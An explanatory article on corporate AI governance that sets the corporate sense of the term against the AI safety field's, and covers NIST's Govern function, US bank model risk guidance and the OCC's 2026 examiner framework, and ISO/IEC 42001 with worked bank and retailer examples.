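# Corporate AI governance: responsible AI programs, risk management and ISO/IEC 42001

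## What do companies mean by "AI governance", and how does the AI safety field use the term?

Companies use "AI governance" to mean the rules, roles, processes and tools with which an organisation directs and controls the AI it builds, buys and uses. "Corporate AI governance" is the clearer name for this. In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing severe harm from increasingly capable AI, the term means the study and practice of how states, companies and other institutions can steer the development of advanced AI.

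The term "AI governance" covers both whether a bank may use a model that estimates, from an applicant's income and payment history, how likely that person is to repay a loan, and whether anyone should be free to train an AI far more capable than the ones that exist now. The bank can largely settle its question in-house, by having a committee review test results and sign off. No existing committee could settle the question about training, and politicians have taken it up. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on AI "superintelligence", as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

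### The corporate meaning

Researchers in information systems define corporate AI governance as a system of rules, practices, processes and technological tools for keeping an organisation's use of AI in line with its strategy and values, the law, and the ethical principles it has adopted. "Use" here covers everything from the first idea for a system to its design, operation and retirement, so the definition applies to a retailer that rents a chatbot as well as to the firm that trained it. The tools include software that checks a model for bias or helps people understand its outputs. A later version of the definition omits the tools and adds the requirements of stakeholders, such as customers and regulators.

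Some earlier business definitions of AI governance required only that AI serve the organisation's strategy and objectives. Under those definitions, a lender would have governed its AI well even if its model profitably rejected creditworthy applicants from one neighbourhood. Adding law and ethics to the definition solves most of this problem, but the organisation still chooses its own ethical principles, and undemanding ones are easier to meet.

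Companies had other kinds of governance before AI arrived, and AI governance sits among them:

- Corporate governance is the direction and control of the firm as a whole, including what its managers owe to shareholders and to everyone else.
- IT governance settles who may decide about the firm's computer systems, and who answers for those decisions.
- Data governance does the same for data.

Corporate AI governance is usually considered part of both corporate governance and IT governance, and it partly overlaps with data governance. In the case of the bank's credit model, the board decides how much the bank may lose on bad loans, IT governance covers who may change the software, and data governance covers whether the bank may use applicants' payment histories at all. AI governance adds a judgement about whether the model's predictions are good enough to lend on, which rules about data do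 not settle.

A company that already reviews every software change can add questions about models to that review, which takes less work than setting up a second committee. AI has its own rules mainly because a model can learn and change in ways that ordinary software does not. Once companies are used to this, AI governance may well become part of IT governance. The scholarship behind these definitions was nearly all conceptual up to 2021, with only a handful of empirical studies, so the definitions are a better guide to the purpose of such governance than to what companies do.

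### The meaning in AI safety

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, gave an early full statement of the safety field's meaning in his research agenda *AI Governance*. Dafoe (2018) wrote that the field of AI governance "studies how humanity can best navigate the transition to ...". By "advanced AI" he loosely meant systems substantially more capable and more dangerous than those of 2018.

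Dafoe distinguished AI governance, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI, from AI safety in the narrow sense, which deals with the technical side of how to build it. People in the field sometimes use "governance" more casually to mean all the non-technical work needed to address AI risk.

Dafoe illustrated the work with a hypothetical year in which a leading AI laboratory comes to believe that a big push would give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in strategic fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion or perhaps AI research itself. Nobody knows which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. Researchers would need to work out what the laboratory and governments should do, and what agreements would keep firms and countries from racing each other. The agenda divides the research into three clusters: the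 technical landscape (what AI can do and how fast it advances), AI politics (how firms, governments and publics are likely to behave), and ideal governance (what arrangements people would choose if they could).

The dangers Dafoe had in mind are very large:

- Surveillance and manipulation by AI could make dictatorship robust.
- AI could upset the military balance and set off a war between great powers.
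- Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, with human extinction as a possible result.
- Competition could slowly force everyone to give up what they value in order to keep up.

Dafoe did not claim that any of this was probable. The agenda focuses on extreme risks because its intended readers were scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes. It focuses more on risks than on opportunities partly because markets are less likely to address risks. All four dangers are negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them.

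The definition later widened. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), a set of slides, separated a descriptive sense of governance (the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws) from a normative one (a good set of such processes, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive). *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), a handbook chapter, included all the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, plus the policy and research efforts to make it go well. Read literally, this definition covers the bank's rule for approving credit models, since that rule is a norm that shapes how AI gets deployed. Corporate AI governance would then be part of a larger subject, though its practitioners and those in AI safety still look at and worry about very different things.

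### Five differences

| | Corporate AI governance | AI governance in the safety field |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | The company's board, managers and staff | States, international bodies and AI developers, with researchers advising them |
| What they govern | The AI that the company builds, buys or uses | The development and use of advanced AI across the world |
| Whose harm counts | The company's own, and other people's as far as law, stakeholders or its principles require | Everyone's, including people abroad and later generations |
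| Instruments | Policies, approvals, tests, logs, staff training, contracts | Laws, treaties, norms, licences, disclosure, advice to developers |
| What counts as success | AI that serves the company's aims and stays within the law and its principles | A transition to advanced AI that benefits humanity and avoids catastrophe |

The row on harm explains much of the rest of the table. When a credit model fails, the bank loses money and faces scrutiny from its supervisors, so it has its own reasons to prevent failures. The harms on Dafoe's list would fall mostly on people with no connection to the company that caused them, and only a fraction of the loss would appear in that company's accounts. A developer could follow its own policies fully, break no law, and still help drive a race that leaves everyone less safe. Conversely, a treaty that ended the race would not help a loan officer who wants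 to know whether the bank's model treats applicants fairly.

### Where the two meet, and how people mix them up

Both senses of the term apply to a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. When its managers decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, they apply the company's rules to its own product, which is corporate AI governance by any definition. It is also the kind of decision Dafoe's agenda was written for. Dafoe wanted the people who build advanced AI to have suitable goals, incentives, time and training, and the right "organizational home", and named AI labs among those who would need advice.

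Governments rely on this internal work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, US executive order 14409 of 2026 had federal agencies develop a voluntary framework for AI companies to disclose their models, but it does not require licensing or advance clearance. Under a voluntary scheme like this, officials learn roughly what the developer has tested, recorded and chosen to share.

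The overlap has also grown. Dafoe defined "advanced AI" relative to the systems of 2018, and the language models that an insurer or a law firm can rent in 2026 are far more capable than those systems. An ordinary company may now use a model for customer service whose training and release were matters for the safety field.

Judging from usage, people seem to confuse the two meanings, though there is no well-known case in which this led to a bad decision. In the corporate definition, "alignment" means that a company's use of AI fits its strategy, whereas safety researchers use the word to mean that an AI system's goals match human values. A "head of AI governance" may keep a bank's list of approved models or study treaties on AI development. An "AI governance framework" can be an approval procedure or a plan for an international agency. Even a literature search for organisational AI governance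 can return definitions built on Dafoe's three clusters. The most likely harm is that a director who hears that the company "has AI governance" may wrongly assume that somebody there is dealing with the dangers in the news.

### "Super Intelligence" in US government documents

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump complicated the terminology further with Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

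The technology covered did not change. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order applies to agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. “Super Intelligence” (SI) takes over the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until the end of November, to draft a new definition for Congress.

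The phrase "super intelligence" already had a settled use. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called it "an existing term of art". The AI safety field usually writes it as one word and uses it to mean an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that sense widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence six days before Trump signed the order. Under the order's definition, such a ban would outlaw the bank's credit model.

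Bank supervisors adopted the new word quickly. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, announced a framework for its examiners under the title *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework (OCC, 2026) applies the term to systems that a safety researcher would not call superintelligent. It refers to "non-generative and non-agentic SI models", meaning models that neither compose text or images nor take actions, and gives "a simple rules-based agent" as an example of an SI agent that might carry risk.

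For companies, the main nuisance is translating between terms. Wiley Rein notes that federal terms may now diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own governance documents, nearly all of which still use "AI". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary guidance on AI, has begun to change its wording. Compliance officers can read "SI" in a federal document from October 2026 or later as AI in the ordinary legal sense.

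### Risk, risk tolerance and control

Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad its consequences would be. Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people apply to the bank each month, and its model wrongly rejects one in 200 of them. That is 600 people a year, and if the bank loses $300 of profit on each, the fault costs it $180,000 a year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that fraudsters learn to fool the model and take $20 million. The expected loss from fraud is $200,000 a year, about the same as the loss from wrongful rejections.

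Yet the two risks are very different. The fraud probably would not happen in any given year but could hurt the bank badly if it did, while the wrongful rejections happen every month. The $300 also includes only the bank's loss, not the harm to a family refused a loan it could have repaid. Readers of a company's risk figures need to know whose losses they include.

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation has decided to accept. It can rarely be zero. For example, a bank that wanted no wrongful rejections would have to lend to everybody, so it might decide to accept at most one wrongful rejection in 300. Banks often use the term "risk appetite", and some use it only for the overall amount of risk and "tolerance" for particular limits.

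A control is a specific measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a required test, approval or log. The bank could test the model on old loans before using it, which makes a fault less likely to reach customers. It could require a human signature before the model approves a large loan, which limits the damage from fraud. Comparing predictions with actual repayments each month would reveal errors sooner. The bank then compares the remaining risk with its tolerance, and if the risk is still too high, it can add controls, narrow the model's use or drop the model. All this assumes that the controls work, which for a log means that someone reads it.

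The AI safety field uses the same vocabulary but has much less basis for applying it. Experts disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI, and no institution has the authority to set a risk tolerance for everyone it would harm.

### Laws, voluntary frameworks and certifiable standards

A law binds a company whether or not the company agrees to it, and the state can punish violations. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex and entitles rejected applicants to the reasons for the decision, regardless of the kind of model used to make it.

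A voluntary framework is organised advice. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known American example. A company may adopt all, some or none of it, and no official examiner certifies compliance.

A certifiable standard is also usually voluntary, but it sets requirements that an outsider can check. A certification body, a firm that audits organisations against a standard, issues certificates to those that meet the requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is certifiable. Many other standards contain only guidance, so organisations cannot get certified against them.

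A voluntary standard or framework can become close to mandatory if a customer makes certification a condition of a contract or a legislature writes the framework into a statute. But a government document does not by itself create a duty. The OCC's framework for examiners sets no supervisory expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Companies that meet a standard must also still obey the law, and a certified lender can still be discriminating against its applicants.

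## How does a company decide which AI systems it may use?

A company usually decides through a responsible AI program, which consists of the staff, policies and reviews it uses to apply its stated AI principles. Staff enter each AI system in a register, sort it by risk, review it, and approve or refuse it. They monitor approved systems in use and eventually retire them. Job titles and the number of committees vary a lot between companies, but any large lender would probably put the bank's credit model through some version of these steps.

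### Inventory

The AI inventory is the company's register of the AI systems it builds, buys or uses. The manager who wants the credit model normally enters it in the register and becomes its owner, the person accountable for it. An entry can hold little more than a name and a supplier. A more useful entry, as described in Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework for examiners, records what the system is and is not for, who may run it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it can take, and when a human must review or suspend it. The credit model's entry might limit its use to personal loans under $50,000 and rule out business loans.

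AI inventories fail mostly by leaving systems out, and those systems then go unreviewed. An employee may paste customer files into a chatbot on a personal account. A supplier may add an AI feature to software the company bought years ago, without the purchasing department noticing. A company that relies on staff to report their own tools will miss many of these cases, though it can catch some by comparing the inventory with invoices and network logs.

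### Risk tiering

Risk tiering means sorting AI systems by their possible consequences so that riskier ones get stricter review. Typically, the system's owner fills in a questionnaire, and the risk staff confirm or change the result. In a three-tier scheme, a manager might approve systems in the lowest tier, specialists might review those in the middle, and a committee might decide on those in the highest. The record should include the answers as well as the tier, so that someone can check them later.

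Technical sophistication is a poor guide to a system's tier. According to the OCC, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal text. If the agent pays every invoice under $5,000 that matches a purchase order, a fraudster who learns to produce matching invoices could collect on hundreds of them overnight, and the bank might never recover the money. If the drafting model invents a figure in a memo, an employee has a chance to notice before anyone acts on it.

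The OCC's factors include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how much the system does without a human. Most banks would put the credit model in a high tier because it affects whether people can borrow.

Owners have a reason to prefer a low tier, since it means less work and an earlier launch. Tiers also go out of date. If staff start sending the drafting model's text straight to customers, the model is the same but the consequences are quite different, so the bank needs to tier each use separately and review the tier when the use changes.

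### Review and approval

People who did not build the credit model should review it. They might run it on old loans, compare its error rates for different groups of applicants, and try to fool it with false information. Lawyers check whether the bank can give rejected applicants proper reasons. The reviewers record their tests, the results, the model's known limits and any remaining objections. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of NIST's voluntary framework, also calls for companies to document the risks they will not or cannot measure.

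Reviews often go wrong because they happen too late. If reviewers first see the model a week before its launch, they will find it hard to ask for a redesign. NIST places a first go/no-go decision much earlier, when the company understands the system's purpose and likely effects but may not have built anything yet. Reviewers can also rely too heavily on a supplier's tests, whose results may reflect another lender's customers.

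A committee or a named executive then approves a high-tier system, refuses it, sends it back for more work, or approves it with conditions, such as a human signature on every loan above $20,000. The record should name the decision-maker and give the reasons, the conditions and a date for the next review. If a committee has never refused a system, the earlier screening may be good, or the committee may be approving systems without proper review. Its written reasons and conditions are the best way to tell. Temporary exceptions also need scrutiny, because they easily become permanent.

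### Monitoring and retirement

After launch, the owner compares the model's performance with limits set at approval, and risk staff check the owner's work. They record the results, complaints, incidents, changes to the model, and cases in which a loan officer overruled it. Checking average performance is not enough, because a payments agent with an excellent average could still make one ruinous transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring under the OCC's framework may also cover rare events that could do material harm.

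Monitoring does little good if the person who sees the warning has no authority to stop the system. It can also miss changes to the model. If a supplier updates a model that a bank rents, the bank may end up using a version that nobody there has reviewed.

The owner usually proposes retirement, and the risk and technology staff confirm that it is safe. They record the date, the reason, the replacement and where the old decisions are stored. A rejected applicant may complain years later, and the bank will struggle to explain the decision if it has deleted the model and its logs. Retirement can also fail if staff overlook a connection to the system. For example, the marketing department may have been using the credit scores to decide who receives offers, or an agent's passwords may still work after the project has ended.

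### The NIST framework and its Govern function

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework arranges this work into four functions. Govern covers the rules, roles and culture of the whole organisation, while the other three apply to particular systems. In Map, the company establishes a system's purpose, setting and possible effects. In Measure, it tests and tracks the system's risks, and in Manage, it responds to them. The company can move back and forth between the functions as it learns more.

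Govern has six categories with 19 subcategories between them. The numbers in the table are NIST's own.

| Category | What a company should have |
|---|---|
| Govern 1: policies and processes | A documented understanding of the laws that apply (1.1); policies that include the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness (1.2); a way to match the amount of risk work to its risk tolerance (1.3); transparent procedures and controls for managing risk (1.4); regular reviews of the risk process, with clear roles (1.5); an AI inventory with enough resources (1.6); a safe procedure for retiring systems (1.7) |
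| Govern 2: accountability | Documented roles and lines of communication (2.1); risk training for staff and partners (2.2); executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (2.3) |
| Govern 3: diversity and human oversight | A diverse team to inform decisions about risk (3.1); defined roles for the people who work with AI systems and oversee them (3.2) |
| Govern 4: culture | Practices that encourage critical thinking and put safety first (4.1); teams that document and communicate risks and effects (4.2); arrangements for testing, spotting incidents and sharing information (4.3) |
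| Govern 5: outside views | A way to collect and use feedback from people outside the team about effects on individuals and society (5.1); a regular route for that feedback into the system's design (5.2) |
| Govern 6: suppliers | Policies on risks from third parties, including infringement of their intellectual property (6.1); contingency plans for failures in high-risk data or systems from outside (6.2) |

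The subcategories describe outcomes, and NIST leaves the method to the company. Subcategory 1.6 calls for "mechanisms" to inventory AI systems but doesn't specify whether a spreadsheet is enough or whether the inventory should include employees' own chatbots. A companion guide, the Playbook, suggests specific actions, but it is also voluntary.

This flexibility makes sense for a document written for both national banks and five-person firms, but it also makes it hard for a company to fall short of it. A supplier that "follows the NIST framework" may have adopted all 19 subcategories or a handful. A customer would learn more by asking to see the supplier's inventory of AI systems and asking which system it last refused.

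NIST may have to rewrite Govern 3. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Govern 3 opens by giving priority to workforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", so NIST can hardly comply without changing it. Subcategory 3.1 covers diversity of disciplines, experience and expertise as well as demographics, and NIST could keep the first three. Subcategory 3.2, on human oversight, does not mention diversity.

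In August 2026, NIST still listed the revised version as in progress, so the 2023 text remained current. A company that cites Govern 3 in its policies should check whether NIST has since replaced it.

### Model risk management in banks

Banks could draw on a more demanding tradition called model risk management, the practice of limiting losses from wrong or misused quantitative models. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on it in April 2011, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. Even a good model can cause losses if it is misused, for example when a bank applies its personal-loan model to business loans.

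At the centre of SR 11-7 was validation, a check by people independent of the developers that a model is sound and works as intended. It had three main parts:

- In a review of conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's theory, data and assumptions. They might object that the developers used only loans from years of low unemployment.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether staff run the model properly and whether it still suits current customers and economic conditions.
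- Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened.

The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning independent criticism from people who are objective, understand the model, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. This definition excludes a skilled validator whom the head of lending can ignore and a senior one whose bonus depends on the launch.

In a simple outcomes analysis with invented numbers, a model predicted 400 defaults among 10,000 loans (4%), and a year later the bank counted 600 (6%). If each loan independently had a 4% chance of default, the standard deviation of the total would be √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20. The actual count was 200 above the prediction, about ten standard deviations, so ordinary bad luck is not a plausible explanation. A recession might explain the gap, because it makes many borrowers default together,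 while the calculation assumes that loans default independently.

The validators then divide the loans by where people applied:

| Invented figures | Loans | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | 7,000 | 280 | 290 |
| Online | 3,000 | 120 | 310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 600 |

The model did well in the branches and badly online, where more than 10% of borrowers defaulted. A recession would probably have hurt both groups. The validators might suspect that online applicants overstate their incomes, and the bank could stop using the model for online loans until it has checked. If each default costs the bank $5,000, the 200 extra defaults cost it $1 million.

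A major limitation of this method is that the bank sees repayments only from people it lent to, so the comparison cannot directly reveal creditworthy applicants whom the model wrongly rejected. Validators can look for them in other ways, for example by approving a small random sample of applicants the model would have rejected, but that costs money. Outcomes analysis is also slow, because borrowers can take a year or more to default.

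### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced the 2011 guidance with a new text, issued as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, and that the agencies expect banks to fit these to their size and their use of models. The agencies consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and to smaller banks with unusually heavy exposure to model risk.

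The guidance sets no enforceable standards. The OCC's bulletin states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, ruling out criticism for non-compliance "alone". Under the FDIC's wording, examiners could presumably still criticize a bank for reckless loans it made after skipping validation.

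The most important change for AI is that the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore still covers the credit model, but not a chatbot that explains the loan to the same customer. The OCC's example of a simple payments agent seems to be excluded for two reasons, since the guidance also leaves out rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it.

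The agencies had some technical reasons for caution. Outcomes analysis needs predictions that turn out right or wrong, such as whether a loan will default. A chatbot may explain the same fee differently each time a customer asks, and someone has to judge whether each answer was good enough. Still, banks were already using these systems. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, proposes a good test of whether a bank is in control. The bank should be able to name the individual accountable for every AI agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call.

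*SR 26-2 regulates your models not your AI agents*, a blog post by the software vendor CIMCON, cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 banking professionals published in June 2026. In it, 72% named emergency shutdown or reporting AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area. The survey doesn't support CIMCON's conclusion that nearly three in four banks are not confident they could shut down a malfunctioning AI. The 72% figure combines two different problems, counts people and not banks, and shows only which area each respondent considered weakest.

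In April the agencies promised a request for information, a public call for comments, on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They said it would come "in the near future", but appear not to have issued it by early December 2026.

### How bank supervisors addressed the gap

In June 2026, supervisors from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask whether banks' AI systems could reach or infer data beyond their authorised limits, whether banks could shut the systems down, and whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the banks' own standards. This account comes from unnamed sources in a Reuters story that PYMNTS summarised in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The supervisors reportedly wanted only to understand what banks were doing.

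By October, regulators were also asking about Chinese-developed technology, AI agents in cyber defence and control over increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026). In July, however, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had favoured lighter oversight for low-risk AI (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026).

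In September, the state regulators' umbrella group released a more concrete document, a playbook with the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026), and most US banks are far below the $30 billion threshold in the federal guidance. The playbook also covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision (PYMNTS, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026).

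The OCC followed on 4 November 2026 with its examiner framework, Bulletin 2026-54. It is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Its sixteen components fall into six pillars, and two of them, human control and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars:

- Purpose covers what the system may do. Its one component is defined purpose and permitted use.
- Risk covers the consequences if the system's output or action is unfit. Its component is risk classification.
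- Control covers ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions: human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity.
- Oversight covers who watches the system and who answers for it: governance and accountability, human control, performance monitoring, and reporting.
- Resilience covers detecting failures and recovering from them while essential services continue: operational resilience and cybersecurity.
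- Assurance covers evidence that the controls still work: testing, documentation, supplier risk and internal audit.

The component on human control distinguishes two arrangements that companies often confuse. With a human "in the loop", a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can, in practice, step in. The OCC kept a human in the loop when it used AI to help prepare the framework, because a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. A payments agent that handles thousands of transactions an hour could hardly wait for a person to approve each one, so its bank would need a human on the loop, limits on each payment and a shutdown procedure that staff have rehearsed.

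The framework helps examiners think about AI without making it a separate risk category. If the payments agent sends money to a fraudster, the loss is an ordinary operational loss. The bank need not define a separate risk appetite for AI. Banks also do not have to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

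Many banks will probably comply anyway. Schroeder observed in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) that banks typically follow such guidance closely even when it does not bind them. A compliance officer who knows which sixteen subjects an examiner may raise has good reason to prepare an answer to each, but prepared answers do not guarantee that anyone has tested the shutdown procedure.

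## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and what does a certificate show?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to run an AI management system, a set of policies, objectives and processes for its AI that it keeps checking and improving. A certificate shows that outside auditors found such a system operating within the scope the organisation chose for the audit, but it does not show that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe.

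The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. Companies already certified for quality (ISO 9001) or information security (ISO/IEC 27001) will find it familiar because it has the same clause titles and much of the same wording (ISO, 2023). To conform, a company must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10, whereas it can choose which parts of the NIST framework to apply.

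Those clauses form a cycle. The organisation plans (clauses 4 to 6), operates (7 and 8), checks (9) and corrects (10), then plans again using what it has learned. For example, suppose a Dutch retailer receives 4,000 job applications a month and rents software that scores each one from 0 to 100. Recruiters read only the applications that score 60 or more.

### Planning: clauses 4 to 6

Under Clause 4, on context, the retailer lists the people and bodies with a stake in its AI, such as applicants, recruiters and regulators, and decides which of their requirements it will address. It must also decide whether climate change is a relevant issue, though it probably isn't for this software. It then writes down the scope of its AI management system as "the use of AI to screen applications for shop and warehouse jobs", which leaves out the chatbot on its website.

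The retailer must also determine its role. *ISO 42001* (Gierl, 2026) describes three: producers design and train models, providers offer AI systems to others, and users operate systems that someone else built. The retailer is a user, so its risk assessment focuses on what the software does to applicants and how much recruiters rely on the scores. If it also trained its own model, it would have to cover a producer's duties as well as a user's. Gierl works for Schellman, an American certification body that sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

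Clause 5 requires top management to commit to the system, approve an AI policy and assign responsibilities. If the scope covers only part of an organisation, ISO defines top management as the people who run that part. The retailer's head of personnel could therefore satisfy clause 5 without much involvement from the chief executive.

Most of the analysis falls under Clause 6. In the AI system impact assessment, the retailer documents how the software may affect individuals, groups and society. A qualified person may miss out on a job. Parents and carers may be disadvantaged as a group if the software marks down career gaps. If many employers use the same software, they may all reject the same people. In the risk assessment, the retailer estimates how likely such events are and how bad the consequences would be, including lawsuits and unfilled jobs.

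ISO/IEC 42001 lists the risk assessment before the impact assessment, but the order of its requirements has no significance. In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, also written for Schellman, Manimbo and Sigman (2026) expect companies to assess impacts first, because the results determine which risks deserve attention.

The retailer then decides what to do about each risk. It requires the share of applicants who pass the screening in any group to be at least 80% of the share in the most successful group, a limit borrowed from a rule of thumb in American employment law. Staff will compare the shares every month. Recruiters will also read a random 5% of the applications that the software rejects.

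The retailer records these choices in the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls an organisation applies and justifies those it leaves out. It compares its own controls with the reference list in Annex A of the standard. It leaves out the control on preparing training data, because the supplier does all the training, and adds the 5% sample, which Annex A does not list. ISO allows both. The statement must reflect every risk the organisation has identified, but a risk that nobody thought of leaves no visible gap, so a statement that looks complete can still have serious omissions.

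### Operating: clauses 7 and 8

Clause 7 covers the money, competent staff, awareness of the policy, communication and controlled documents that the management system needs. The retailer trains its recruiters to question a score and keeps a record of who attended. Under Clause 8, the retailer applies its controls and repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals or when something important changes.

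In March, the supplier updates the scoring model and notifies the IT department, which installs the update but tells nobody in personnel. At about the same time, the analyst who runs the monthly comparison moves to another job.

### Checking and correcting: clauses 9 and 10

Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and regular management reviews. Internal auditors may be employees or outsiders working on the company's behalf, but they should not audit their own work. In June, the retailer's auditor asks for the last six monthly comparisons and gets only three. The shortfall is a nonconformity, ISO's term for failing to meet a requirement, including one the company set for itself.

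Staff run the missing comparison on the 12,000 applications since the update:

| Invented figures, March to June | Applications | Passed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long career gap | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Career gap of more than a year | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |

The second share is 60% of the first, below the retailer's limit of 80%. At the limit, 800 applicants with career gaps would have passed, 200 more than did.

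Clause 10 requires the retailer to deal with both the failure and its cause. The retailer stops using the scores to reject people, and recruiters read the 1,400 rejected applications from people with career gaps. That repairs some of the damage but would not prevent a repeat. The corrective action has to eliminate the cause, so the retailer names a deputy for the comparison and bars IT from installing an update until the personnel department has tested it on old applications. After the next update, the auditor checks whether the new rule worked. Management considers the failure and the response at its next review, and the cycle starts again.

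The limit of 80% was the retailer's own choice. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no performance threshold for a model, and a company that had written 50% into its procedures would have found the same software acceptable. This is reasonable, since no single figure for accuracy or fairness could suit a hiring tool, a mining robot and a translation service. But two companies with identical certificates may hold their AI to very different standards.

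### The controls in Annex A

Annex A has 38 controls in nine areas. The final draft that ISO (2023) circulated in September 2023 has a separate guidance heading for each control, and the headings add up as follows:

| Area | Controls | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | The AI policy, its fit with other policies, its review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles and responsibilities; a way for people to report concerns |
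| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of the resources used, including data, tools, computing and people |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | The process and its records; effects on individuals and groups; effects on society |
| A.6 AI system life cycle | 9 | Objectives and processes for responsible development; requirements, design records, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documents and event logs |
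| A.7 Data | 5 | Data for development; its acquisition, quality, origin and preparation |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Instructions for users, outside reporting, notice of incidents, other information for interested parties |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Processes and objectives for responsible use; keeping to the intended use |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers |

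Secondary accounts of the controls can be unreliable. Gierl's article gives the correct total, but its counts by area add up to 27. It also places human oversight at A.8.4, which covers the communication of incidents in ISO's draft, so a company that copied its numbering into a Statement of Applicability would confuse the auditor.

For the retailer, the most important areas are A.9 and A.10, since it uses software it did not build. According to Gierl, auditors look for three provisions in supplier contracts and often don't find them: a right to audit the supplier, a deadline for reporting incidents, and terms for ending the contract or getting data back. A written policy on human oversight isn't enough for them either; they also want logs, records of cases that staff escalated, and evidence that staff were trained to overrule the AI.

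Two other ISO standards offer guidance on the hardest parts of this work. ISO/IEC 23894 covers AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers AI impact assessments. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* recommends using ISO/IEC 23894 to design the risk process within ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005 as a working manual for the assessments. Organizations can't be certified to either standard, so a supplier that advertises itself as "certified to ISO/IEC 42005" is misusing the term.

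### How certification works

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without a certificate. If it wants one, it hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the main documents, including the scope and the Statement of Applicability, and judge whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people do what the documents require. The retailer could still be certified despite its missing comparisons. Auditors expect to find some failures, and a failure that the company found and corrected itself is decent evidence that its system works.

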